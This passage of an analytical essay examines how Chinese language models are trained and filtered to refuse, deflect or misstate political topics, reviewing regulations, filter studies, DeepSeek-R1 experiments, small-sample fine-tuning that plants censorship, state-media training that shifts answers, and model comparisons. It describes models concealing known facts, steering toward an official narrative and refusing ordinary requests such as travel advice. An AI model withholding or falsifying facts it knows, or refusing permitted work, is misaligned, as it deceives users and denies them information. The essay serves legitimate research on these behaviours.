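# Censorship-trained Chinese language models as a natural experiment in state-aligned training

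## What are Chinese language models trained not to say, and how is it enforced?

Chinese companies build some of the most widely used large language models, including those of DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), ByteDance (Doubao) and Baidu. Chinese regulations require these companies to keep their public services within political limits, so their models refuse, sidestep or misstate topics such as the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989, the treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, the status of Taiwan and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. Several of these companies also publish their models for anyone to download. Researchers can therefore test whether facts the models were trained to withhold can still be recovered, and whether the models also evade questions outside politics.

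The censorship is uneven, even within one model. In March 2025 Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, asked Alibaba's Qwen chat service five times why Qin Gang, China's former foreign minister, was dismissed. One reply denied that he had been dismissed and described "a normal cadre rotation exchange". The other four acknowledged the dismissal and mentioned reports of an extramarital affair. However, the service had web search switched on, so pages it had just retrieved may have contributed to the franker replies.

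That explanation fits a Tiananmen example less well. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, to summarise the events in Tiananmen Square. Its reasoning covered the start of the protests in April 1989, the mourning for the reformist leader Hu Yaobang, martial law, and the crackdown of 3–4 June, in which many people died. It then answered that it could not provide a summary because the topic was too sensitive. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a similar inconsistency in models from Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax, which sometimes answer correctly on subjects their developers trained them to censor. A model's suppressed knowledge consists of facts it can produce under some conditions but withholds or contradicts under ordinary questioning.

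### How a model is made

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and it learns most of what it can recall about the world. During post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers users, first by training it on examples of instructions with suitable replies, then by using reinforcement learning to reward the kinds of reply the developer prefers. The model learns to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions during post-training, and it can learn to refuse questions about 1989 in the same way.

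Censorship training is any training step that makes a model refuse or deflect questions about politically restricted subjects, or misstate the facts about them. A model refuses when it says explicitly that it will not answer, and deflects when it avoids the question without openly refusing. Narrative steering is harder to notice because the user gets a full answer, but one framed to match the official account.

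The last stage is deployment. The company runs the model on its servers and offers it through a website or a programming interface, usually with a search tool, a system prompt (standing instructions that the user never sees), and filters that check the user's input and the model's output.

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. They can then run the model without the provider's filters, choose the first words of its reply, read its internal activity while it works, or retrain it. Users can't do any of this through a chat window.

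### The rules

The main legal text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in effect since August 2023 and enforced by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Ablove and colleagues quote its requirement that providers "uphold the core socialist values" and generate nothing that may harm national security or that other laws forbid. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could use AI alignment methods for censorship, also lists incitement to overturn the socialist system and "harming the nation's image" as prohibited output. These rules are too vague for an engineer to tell which replies will pass.

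Two technical documents fill the gap. The first is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), issued by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, it sets the criteria for the security assessment in Article 17 of the Interim Measures. A provider carries out the assessment itself or hires an outside agency, and submits the report when it registers its service with the regulator. Services must register before they launch publicly, and 611 services and 306 apps had done so by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026).

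The second document is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), issued by China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards administration (SAC). It took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters include Alibaba's cloud arm, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, so these companies helped write the requirements used to test their own models.

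Both documents work from the same list of 31 risks. Eight of these fall under violations of core socialist values, a group that takes in subversion, harm to the national image and separatism, but also terrorism and obscenity. The rest concern discrimination, commercial misconduct, the rights of individuals and the reliability of specialised services. Tiananmen appears nowhere on the list. Providers translate the risks into keywords and test questions, for which both documents give the same figures:

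| What the provider prepares | Minimum size | Minimum sample in the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 entries | – | – |
| Questions that may draw out risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% of replies free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

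The standard uses the 90% and 5% marks for separate question banks, and the 5% ceiling applies only to the last bank. CEIAS instead presents both marks as parts of a single 2,000-question test.

The figures also differ in legal weight. In the 2024 document, the pass marks are requirements, while the sizes are recommendations that cannot change the overall verdict. In the 2025 standard, only the 90% mark is in the main text, and the rest of the table comes from an appendix labelled "for reference". The GB/T in its name denotes a recommended standard. In the preface to its translation of the 2025 standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the competition among Chinese developers. Still, a company that wants its filing accepted has good reason to treat the numbers as targets.

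The 90% pass mark alone puts less pressure on political answers than it seems to. Three of the 31 risks are plainly about politics, and each needs at least 50 questions. At the minimum sizes, that makes 150 of 2,000 questions, or 7.5%, so a model could fail all of them and still pass if it did well on the rest. The bank of questions to refuse mostly makes up for this, because the same three risks account for at least 60 of its 500 questions, or 12%, and a model may miss only 5%.

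A model that refused every question about China would exceed the ceiling on wrongful refusals, because SAMR and SAC want the bank of questions it should answer to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnicity, history and "heroic martyrs". The model has to answer many questions about Chinese politics and history without harming the national image, and it can do both by following the official line. TC260 also tells providers to guide the model towards "positive" content. Neither document specifies whether a model should answer or refuse a plain factual question about June 1989. Each provider makes that decision when it draws up its own question banks, which it keeps private, and it has little to gain from leniency.

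### Data, weights and service

Controls can apply to the training data, the model, or the service around it, and the 2025 standard has a chapter on each.

Providers must sample every source of training data and discard any in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". They must then filter what remains. At least 96% of items should pass when an assessor checks 4,000 or more by hand, and at least 98% should pass an automated check of a tenth of the data. The 2024 document also bars providers from training on any information that China's network regulations block. A companion standard, SAMR and SAC's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, covers training data in more detail. China finalised it in April 2025, though CSET had found no public copy of the full text when it translated the draft.

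These filters evidently miss some material, because QwQ-32B was able to recite the chronology of the 1989 protests. If they worked perfectly, a model would never learn the censored facts and would have no knowledge to suppress. Ablove and colleagues consider it effectively impossible to exclude all objectionable content from the amount of text developers train on. The text that gets through can still lean towards the official account, since a good deal of Chinese-language text comes from state media.

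SAMR and SAC tell developers to treat output safety as a primary measure of quality during training. The methods they suggest include tuning the model against a bank of risky questions and fine-tuning it on replies that human annotators have labelled for safety. The 90% mark applies to "model-generated content", which means text that comes directly from the model without further processing, so filtering out bad replies before they reach the user doesn't improve the score. The provider has to change the model itself, and if it later publishes the weights, those weights will include the change. TC260 also requires a company that builds its service on someone else's foundation model to choose one that has been through filing, so a developer who wants domestic customers needs a compliant model.

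Within the service, providers use keywords and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to check what users type, and they suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited content. The 2024 document set the threshold for suspension at three offending inputs in a row or five in a day. If a provider supplies a model as a service, the model needs a keyword module to review its output even when it runs on a customer's own phone or laptop. The rule does not apply to a researcher who downloads only the model's weights.

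### Blocking in the chat services

Ablove and colleagues presented their study of this outer layer at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 questions likely to provoke censorship, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They sent these 240 queries five times each to Baidu's chat service, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen, using a script that typed into each website at a human pace. The researchers also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the company's server to compare what the server sent with what the page displayed.

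The server's response did not always match what the user saw. When Qwen was asked who the leader of China is, the server sent a complete and correct answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw a connection error and a warning about inappropriate content. In such cases, the model answers the question and a separate program withdraws the answer.

All five services could block at the input, before the model wrote anything, and at the output, while the reply was arriving. Baidu, DeepSeek and Kimi could also block after a web search had returned its results. Input blocking was very consistent. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same queries in all five runs, and all four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both Chinese scripts. Output blocking was erratic, with only 29 of 349 affected queries blocked every time, because the output filter checks the model's reply, which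 can change from run to run while the query stays the same. Every query blocked at the input contained a combination of keywords that triggered the filter on its own, which is consistent with the keyword libraries in the standards.

Baidu blocked 186 of the 240 queries at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. These counts measure only filtering, so they are a poor guide to censorship as a whole. Doubao's low count could mean that the company is more permissive or that its model's answers rarely need blocking, and the researchers did not set out to determine which. They also found refusals by the models themselves. For DeepSeek they counted 36 refusals and 230 blocks, and on average such refusals appeared in only three of five runs. They conclude that companies add filters because training alone is too unreliable to meet a strict legal duty. Comparing refusals with blocks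 somewhat understates the models' share of the censorship, because a question blocked at the input never reaches the model.

Users would struggle to tell these cases apart. DeepSeek's input block appeared as an ordinary chat message with no warning, and only the network traffic showed that it came from a filter.

### Censorship in the weights of DeepSeek-R1

Naseh and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose weights DeepSeek published in January 2025. They ran their experiments on open-weight models rather than through DeepSeek's chat service, so the service's filters did not apply.

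The researchers built their own set of questions that R1 censored for political reasons, because about 83% of the 1,156 prompts in an existing collection on sensitive Chinese topics also drew refusals from an American model, OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Many of those prompts asked for something harmful in a Chinese setting, which most developers train their models to refuse. For the new set, the researchers derived 96 categories of sensitive topic from 1,965 articles that censors had removed from the Chinese internet and that the news organisation China Digital Times had archived. They gathered questions on these topics from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They then dropped every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, put the rest to R1, and kept those that R1 censored. This left about 10,030 prompts in English.

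The set includes only questions that R1 censored, so its size doesn't show how often R1 censors. To measure that, the researchers tested R1 on 30 newly written questions in each of the 96 categories. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% in 86. The rates were lowest for the Dalai Lama (77%), a category on smog and the Lei Yang case (73%), and the Great Leap Forward (67%). These rates apply only to topics the researchers had picked for their sensitivity, but R1 censored nearly all the questions on those topics.

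R1 normally writes a long passage of reasoning before it answers, but on the censored prompts it left that passage empty. In 97.3% of cases it replied with a stock passage praising the government's position, and in 2.7% it openly refused. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 wrote that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times and that reunification will surely come. One would expect this narrative steering from a model whose developer must keep wrongful refusals below 5%.

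A further test counts against the possibility that a hidden word filter, packaged with the model, explains the result. The researchers gave R1 English translations of the deleted Chinese articles, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and asked it to summarize or translate them. They saw no censorship, although a keyword filter would have been triggered at least as strongly by these texts as by a short question. R1 appears to have learned a response to direct questions on certain subjects, which is what training on example questions and answers would produce.

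### Related models and the effect of distillation

DeepSeek also released six smaller models made from R1 by distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. It trained existing Qwen and Llama models (Llama is Meta's open-weight family) on roughly 800,000 samples. Naseh and colleagues ran all 10,030 prompts through the six models. Between 0.15% and 0.30% of each model's replies were censored, or about 15 to 30 prompts, most of them about Tiananmen. R1's skill at mathematics and programming had carried over, but almost none of its political behaviour had. The researchers think it plausible that a few censored samples had slipped into the training data, though they did not establish this.

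They then tested whether a developer could deliberately pass on the censorship by training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on a standard set of 1,000 reasoning examples mixed with some of R1's censored replies about Taiwan. With 10 such replies, the model gave censored answers to 82% of new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it did so for 95.5%. Replacing the 10 replies with a fixed refusal raised the rate from 82% to 98.5%. Scores on mathematics and science benchmarks hardly changed. However, the censorship spread to other sensitive Chinese topics that the added examples had not covered, and the model skipped its reasoning more often on ordinary science questions, though its answers were not necessarily wrong. A very small amount of censored data is therefore enough, and its absence from DeepSeek's 800,000 samples would explain why the distilled models showed almost no censorship.

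DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored its answers to about 13% of the prompts when the researchers ran it on Microsoft's Azure cloud. This suggests that much of R1's censorship came from later training. But the comparison favours V3 because the prompts were chosen for R1's failures, and a model that censors different topics would look less censored on this set than it is.

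The same caution applies to QwQ-32B, which clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts when run locally. The same model was significantly stricter on Alibaba's official website. A study that used only the website would have overstated how much censorship is in the model's weights.

### Why the layer matters

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a comparison of ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community, distinguishes filters on a provider's servers, which affect only that provider's service, from restrictions in the weights, which are carried into every copy and later adaptation. Only censorship in the weights can provide evidence on whether learning to evade some questions changes how a model handles other questions, because a filter can suppress every mention of 1989 without changing the model.

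Experiments on the two questions therefore need the model weights, and a commercial host is an imperfect substitute. CEIAS sent its questions through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosting companies. CEIAS warns that these companies may add their own system prompts or run modified versions of a model.

Even with access to a model's weights, it can be unclear why the model fails to answer a question about an event, because the weights reflect both the filtered training data and post-training. A model that never read about the event can give the same empty answer as one that learned not to discuss it, but only the second has knowledge that could be recovered.

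## Why call this a natural experiment, and what can it identify?

In a natural experiment, something outside the researcher's control exposes one group to an influence but not a similar group, and the researcher compares the two. The textbook example is John Snow's study of cholera in London in 1854. Two companies piped water to the same streets, one from a stretch of the Thames that carried the city's sewage, the other from further upstream. Cholera killed far more people in the houses that took the dirty water. Snow had not decided who bought from which company. Because customers of both lived side by side, little apart from the water could explain the difference.

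Researchers call the influence under study the treatment, and the people who don't receive it the comparison group. Assignment is whatever decides who gets the treatment. Researchers assign the treatment at random in a laboratory, but in a natural experiment they have to argue that assignment was close to random, meaning that it affected the outcome only through the treatment.

Chinese language models fit this description only partly. The treatment could be either the regulations or the censorship training that companies carry out in response. Political scientists mostly study the regulations and ask whether these companies would build such models without them. Research on whether suppressed facts can be recovered and whether evasion spreads is about the training, whatever led the company to do it. The comparison group is usually American models, and assignment depends on where the developer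 is headquartered. This assignment is the weak point, because a company in Hangzhou differs from one in San Francisco in many ways that could affect its models' answers. A comparison within China would avoid some of these differences, but registration is mandatory before a public launch, as CEIAS notes, so there are few untreated Chinese services to compare.

The lack of a good comparison group is less of a problem for showing that a model has suppressed knowledge than for showing that censorship training changed its behavior on other subjects. Showing suppressed knowledge takes only one model that denies a fact under ordinary questioning and states it under other conditions. But to show that the training made a model evasive about medicine or its own abilities, a researcher has to know how the model would have behaved without it. Ideally, the researcher would compare two copies of one model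 that differ only in censorship training, but that comparison is still missing. "Natural experiment" is therefore too generous a term if it implies nearly random assignment. It fits better in the looser sense that researchers are studying systems that others trained for their own reasons.

### Models trained to lie in a laboratory

Researchers who want a cleaner design can take an ordinary model, train it to lie about or conceal something they have chosen, and keep the original for comparison. Naseh and colleagues did much the same in their Taiwan experiment. They knew exactly which censored replies they had added to the training examples and could vary the number, so they could be fairly sure what had made the model start censoring. Outsiders studying DeepSeek-R1 itself have neither its political training examples nor a copy of the model made without them.

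Another advantage of laboratory models is that researchers can check that a model states a fact correctly before they train it not to. If a technique then fails to elicit the fact, the technique is at fault, whereas the same failure on a Chinese model may mean that the model never learned the fact.

However, in laboratory studies, researchers train the model to tell the lie that they then try to detect. A short round of training on one narrow subject may leave a crude trace in the model, and a lie detector that picks up this trace could miss evasion that developed in some other way. For this reason, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* proposes the Chinese models as a more realistic test. These models went through full commercial training, which also taught them to be helpful and accurate, and the companies that built them have a legal and financial interest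 in making the evasion hold up. The censorship covers dozens of subjects, and most of the true answers are on the public record, so researchers can check what a model says.

A laboratory model is better evidence for what a given kind of training causes, because the companies behind the censored models may have filtered the data, trained on approved answers and rewarded refusals all at once, in proportions nobody outside the companies knows. The censored models also cover only one kind of evasion, about the politics of one country. But they are better evidence for whether a method works on a system that its testers did not design.

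### Pan and Xu's comparison of nine models

The clearest numbers on the difference between Chinese and American models come from Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026). They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The four Chinese models were 2023 versions of BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, and a 2025 version of DeepSeek. The other five were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama 2 in its ordinary form and an "uncensored" variant.

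Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June 2023. They drew on events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. They went through the list in 100 separate conversations with each model (fewer with Ernie Bot) and shuffled the order each time.

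When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60.2% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. CEIAS's summary of the study gives a range of 30% to 60% for the Chinese models, which leaves out ChatGLM. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, with BaiChuan's averaging only 172 characters, and the difference remained after Pan and Xu excluded the refusals.

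Error rates separate the Chinese models from the American ones less clearly. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it didn't convey the key components of the correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was only 8.3%, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. BaiChuan's rate may be low partly because it often refused to answer, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

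One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu treat such errors as a sign of censorship because the answers leave out the correct information. But they acknowledge that a model can also invent facts when its training data contained little about the subject.

### What origin brings with it

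A difference in refusals between Chinese and American models could have several causes, because the models differ in more than origin and a simple comparison cannot separate these factors. One factor is training data. Chinese developers train on more Chinese text, and decades of censorship have removed much of what that text would otherwise contain about protests and dissidents. Language is a related factor, since the Chinese text a model is trained on may describe an event differently from the English text.

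The models also differ in size and capability, and small or weak models have less factual knowledge and produce more fabrications. Pan and Xu write that Chinese developers reached the forefront only with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, so the paper's 2023 comparison was mostly between weaker Chinese models and stronger American ones. Practices also vary by company. The American models in this study all trace back to OpenAI or Meta, so their average is weak evidence of what American companies do in general.

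Pan and Xu tried to rule out some of these explanations. They reasoned that biased Chinese text should distort answers most when a model works in Chinese, so they repeated the questions in English for every model except Ernie Bot. Each of these models refused somewhat less in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. This weakens the case for language as the main cause. It is weaker evidence against training data as a whole, because a model can use what it learned from Chinese text when it answers in English.

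Pan and Xu also looked separately at the 30 of the 145 questions that they considered less sensitive, such as questions about regulations or top leaders. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these. If Chinese models were just weaker or more reluctant, they should have done badly here too, so this is good evidence against general weakness. But it doesn't rule out gaps in the training data. Pan and Xu confirmed that a topic was less sensitive by checking that information about it was available on Baidu, a censored search engine. Chinese training text is therefore likely to be adequate on these 30 topics but may be less so on the other 115, and a model with no censorship training might still do worse on those.

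Pan and Xu's measure of refusal has the same weakness. It relied on short replies containing phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" and "I do not know", so a model that honestly admitted its ignorance could count as refusing. They report over 90% agreement between this method and human judgement of whether a model had failed to respond, but this does not show why the model failed.

The timing of one release comes closer to a natural experiment. Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM released before the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, and it refused far less than the Chinese models released afterwards. The American models changed little over the same period. We would expect this pattern if the regulations caused the refusals. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins might explain its openness equally well. They say their study does not establish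 a causal link between regulation and censorship.

The same confounding would affect a study of whether political censorship spreads to nonpolitical topics. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. One refusal doesn't show how often this happens, and a comparison with GPT-4o's travel advice would be confounded by all the other differences between the two companies.

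### An estimate that rests on two American models

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tried to separate political strictness from general caution. They gave four Chinese and four American models 58 political requests and 58 comparably harmful non-political ones. The political requests were for help with acts such as rigging an election, censoring the press or staging a coup, and the others were for help with offences such as hacking and harassment. A model that is merely cautious should refuse more of both kinds, whereas one with political restrictions should be stricter mainly on the political ones.

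| Model | Political requests refused | Non-political requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.7% | 84.2% |
| **American average** | **64.7%** | **94.3%** |
| Doubao | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek | 79.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 87.9% | 100.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.4% | 100.0% |
| **Chinese average** | **88.8%** | **100.0%** |

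On average, the American models refused political requests 29.6 points less often than non-political ones, and the Chinese models refused them 11.2 points less often. The 18.4-point difference between these gaps is the estimate of how much stricter the Chinese models are about politics in particular.

Liu and colleagues then asked how often an arbitrary grouping of the models would produce an estimate this large. They calculated the estimate for each of the 70 ways to split the eight models into two groups of four. In 24.3% of them, it was at least as large as the estimate from the real grouping (p = 0.243), well above the conventional 5% threshold.

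The table shows that the 18.4-point estimate is fragile because nearly all of it comes from GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were unusually willing to help with political requests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 behaved much like the Chinese models. Removing GPT-4o lowers the estimate to 16.8 points, and removing Gemini 3.5 Flash as well lowers it to −0.9, so the Chinese models no longer appear stricter.

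The requests are also a poor measure of censorship. A model that refuses to help plan a coup withholds no information about its government, and most developers in any country would want it to refuse.

### Changing only the place names

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues compared each model with itself. They wrote requests from an ordinary citizen about 18 policies, all for lawful, non-violent activities, and set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in a fictional place. A request about a minimum-wage policy named Guangzhou and Wuhan in one version, Lyon and Marseille in another, and the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale in a third. Only the place names and the word for the government differed between versions. They also varied whether the citizen wanted to organise others or work alone, and whether the citizen supported or opposed the policy, which gave 216 political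 requests in English.

| Models | About China | About a foreign democracy | About a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% refused | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% refused | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% refused | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China and 24.0% of the same requests about a foreign country, a gap of 62 points. Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the request named Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. The models refused requests about fictional places at close to the foreign rate. The two rates would have differed if the models had been reacting to any unfamiliar setting or treating foreign democracies with special leniency.

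This result is much stronger than the comparison by country. Kimi has the same size, training data and developer whether the petition is in Canada or China, so none of these can by itself explain why it answers one request and refuses the other. General caution cannot explain it either, since it would apply to both. The effect also does not depend on one or two models. When the setting changed from foreign to Chinese, the refusal rate rose from 11.1% to 90.3% for DeepSeek, from 11.1% to 84.7% for Kimi, and from 12.5% to 70.8% for Qwen. Doubao already refused 61.1% of requests in foreign settings, and refused 98.6% in Chinese ones. AI systems coded most of the replies, but human coders who checked a sample of 480 found a similar gap, with refusal rates of 77.3% in Chinese settings and 21.6% in foreign ones.

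The experiment shows that mentioning China causes these models to refuse, but not what made them sensitive to China, because Liu and colleagues varied the setting of the request and could not vary the regulations or the training. A developer may have trained the model to refuse in order to satisfy the regulator. But a model could also have learned from ordinary text that people who organise petitions in China can get into trouble, and refuse because its safety training discourages it from putting users in danger. If the second explanation is right, the models should refuse similar requests about other repressive states. Liu and colleagues cannot test this because all their foreign settings were democracies.

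The design also doesn't establish whether refusals come from the models' weights or from content filters. Liu and colleagues tested the commercial models through the providers' own systems and counted a block by a content filter as a refusal, so filters may account for some of the 86.1%. They note that the gap also appears among open-weight models, where it was about 15 points. However, that group consists of only two small models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, so the average mixes an American model with a Chinese one.

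### Organising and criticising

Liu and colleagues chose the other two features of the requests to test a well-known finding about censorship on Chinese social media. King, Pan and Roberts found in 2013 that censors allowed much criticism of the government but removed posts that could help people act together. A model trained with the same priorities should react more strongly to a citizen who gathers supporters than to one who complains.

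On average, the Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise others and 32.6% of requests to write something alone, a difference of 27.1 points. They refused requests opposing the government's policy 15.0 points more often than requests supporting it. Even when the citizen wanted to organise people in support of the government, the models refused 53.7% of the time. There would be little reason to design a system to refuse such requests if the only goal were to protect the government from criticism.

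The companies behind this average differ widely, though. Organising raised refusals by 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but DeepSeek's refusals fell by 2 points. DeepSeek therefore shows no sign of the priority that King, Pan and Roberts described. The pattern is also not limited to Chinese companies, since organising raised refusals by 14.5 points for the American models and by 43 points for the two small open-weight ones. The Chinese models do differ from the American ones in how they treat the government's supporters. Liu and colleagues' regression implies that the American models refused only about 8% of requests to organise in favour of a policy and about 22% of requests to organise against it.

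The Chinese models also restricted more than social media censors do. They refused 41.7% of requests to criticise a policy without organising anyone, for example by writing an opinion piece in the citizen's own name. This average includes the foreign and fictional settings. When asked to classify the requests, the models could mostly tell such criticism from organising, so confusion does not seem to explain the refusals. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may be making models refuse too much because they risk a penalty for letting too much through, but say they cannot use their data to distinguish this from the effects of safety training or of the training text. Rewording a refused request often got the model to comply, so a refusal does not prove that the model cannot answer.

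### Are Western models a neutral control?

American models are an imperfect comparison group because they also react to China. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, they refused 22.9% of requests about China and almost none of the others, although no Chinese regulator had approved them. Something other than Chinese regulation can therefore produce part of the effect, and it may also affect the Chinese models. Subtracting the American gap from the Chinese gap of 62 points leaves about 39 points. This is only a rough estimate of what is special to the Chinese models, since it again relies on comparing models from different countries.

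The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) indicates that American models also hesitate over countries other than China. The study tested ten models, eight American and two from DeepSeek. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, with funding from a trust that Meta set up. One of the ten models was Meta's, and the Board states that the company had no part in the research. In March 2026 the Board asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about the leaders and institutions of ten places. Five of these punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Board sent the requests in English from Australia through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, with those services' extra content filters switched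 off.

On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. This average includes the two DeepSeek models, but several American models showed gaps at least as large. DeepSeek-R1 refused 30% against 4%, and DeepSeek-V3 35% against 7%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% against 16%, Gemini 3 Pro 30% against 1%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 30% against 0%. However, GPT-5.2 treated the two groups almost alike, and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests. A researcher would therefore find a large effect when comparing DeepSeek with Grok but almost none when comparing it with Llama.

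These figures are also relevant to the test that Liu and colleagues could not run. China accounted for one fifth of the requests about restrictive places, so if DeepSeek's models had refused only requests about China, their refusal rates could hardly have exceeded 20%. The rates were 30% and 35%, so both models must also have refused a fair number of requests about other restrictive places. DeepSeek-V3 declined to make a flyer against the Saudi government, for instance, citing Saudi law and the safety of people who might be involved. At least some of DeepSeek's reluctance about China could therefore be part of a wider reluctance to help with protest under repressive governments, which Chinese regulators have no obvious reason to demand.

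The Oversight Board does not claim to know the cause. Models often explained their refusals by citing local laws, risks to the user or a policy against criticising any leader, but they applied these reasons unevenly. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, sometimes saying it would not make such material about any political leader, but produced all five flyers against Donald Trump. As the Board warns, a model's account of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of what caused it. Local law can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwan strongly protects speech yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places.

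American models may also have received some of the treatment through their training data. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traced Chinese state media into the text that developers train on. According to Osmonbekov's *Fortune* article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026), the researchers identified more than three million relevant Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset. Several GPT and Claude models completed distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media between 3% and almost 10% of the time, which suggests that their training data included this material.

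The *Nature* team further trained Llama 2 13B, a model with little or no Chinese state media in its data, on 6,400 news items that the Chinese state had scripted. Osmonbekov reports that the retrained model gave the answer more favourable to Beijing nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 items it described China as democratic, whereas the original model had called it an autocracy. This laboratory experiment, which has a proper comparison, shows that text alone can produce narrative steering, without a regulator's instructions or training in refusal. A Chinese model that repeats the official account may have learned to do so at least partly in the same way.

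Researchers also disagree about which refusals should count as censorship. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to separate political censorship from refusals for safety. They took prompts that are sensitive in China, had a language model rewrite them for other countries, and added prompts based on tweets that had disappeared from X for breaking its rules or at a government's request. They then reduced each prompt to its topic and asked only whether the model could answer questions about it. They counted a refusal at this stage as censorship because the question itself contained nothing harmful. They conclude that most of the seven models they tested, including American and French ones, practised some censorship. The standard is loose, since a model may decline to discuss a topic such as bomb attacks for non-political reasons.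 Even so, the finding is a further reason not to treat American models as free of the behaviour under study.

How much this matters depends on why the American models refuse. If they absorbed part of the official account from Chinese text, comparing Chinese models with them understates the Chinese state's influence. If their refusals are meant to protect users who live under repressive governments, some of the Chinese models' refusals probably have the same source, and subtracting the American refusal rate is the right correction.

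The Oversight Board found a sharper contrast when, instead of requesting flyers, it asked the models yes-or-no questions about whether a government was doing a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest. DeepSeek-V3 favoured the authorities in all 60 of its answers about China, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of its 56. Grok 4 Fast favoured them in 2% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4 in 3%, although Claude gave only 31. The samples are small, and the DeepSeek models were also rather favourable to Cambodia's leaders. But general deference to restrictive governments can't explain the pattern, because DeepSeek-R1 favoured the authorities only 2% of the time on Turkey, which the Board also classed as restrictive.

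## Do the models refuse, change the subject or state falsehoods?

In the Oversight Board's tests, DeepSeek's models refused many requests for protest material and answered questions about China's government in its favour. Both behaviours limit what a user learns, but they have different implications for a model's honesty.

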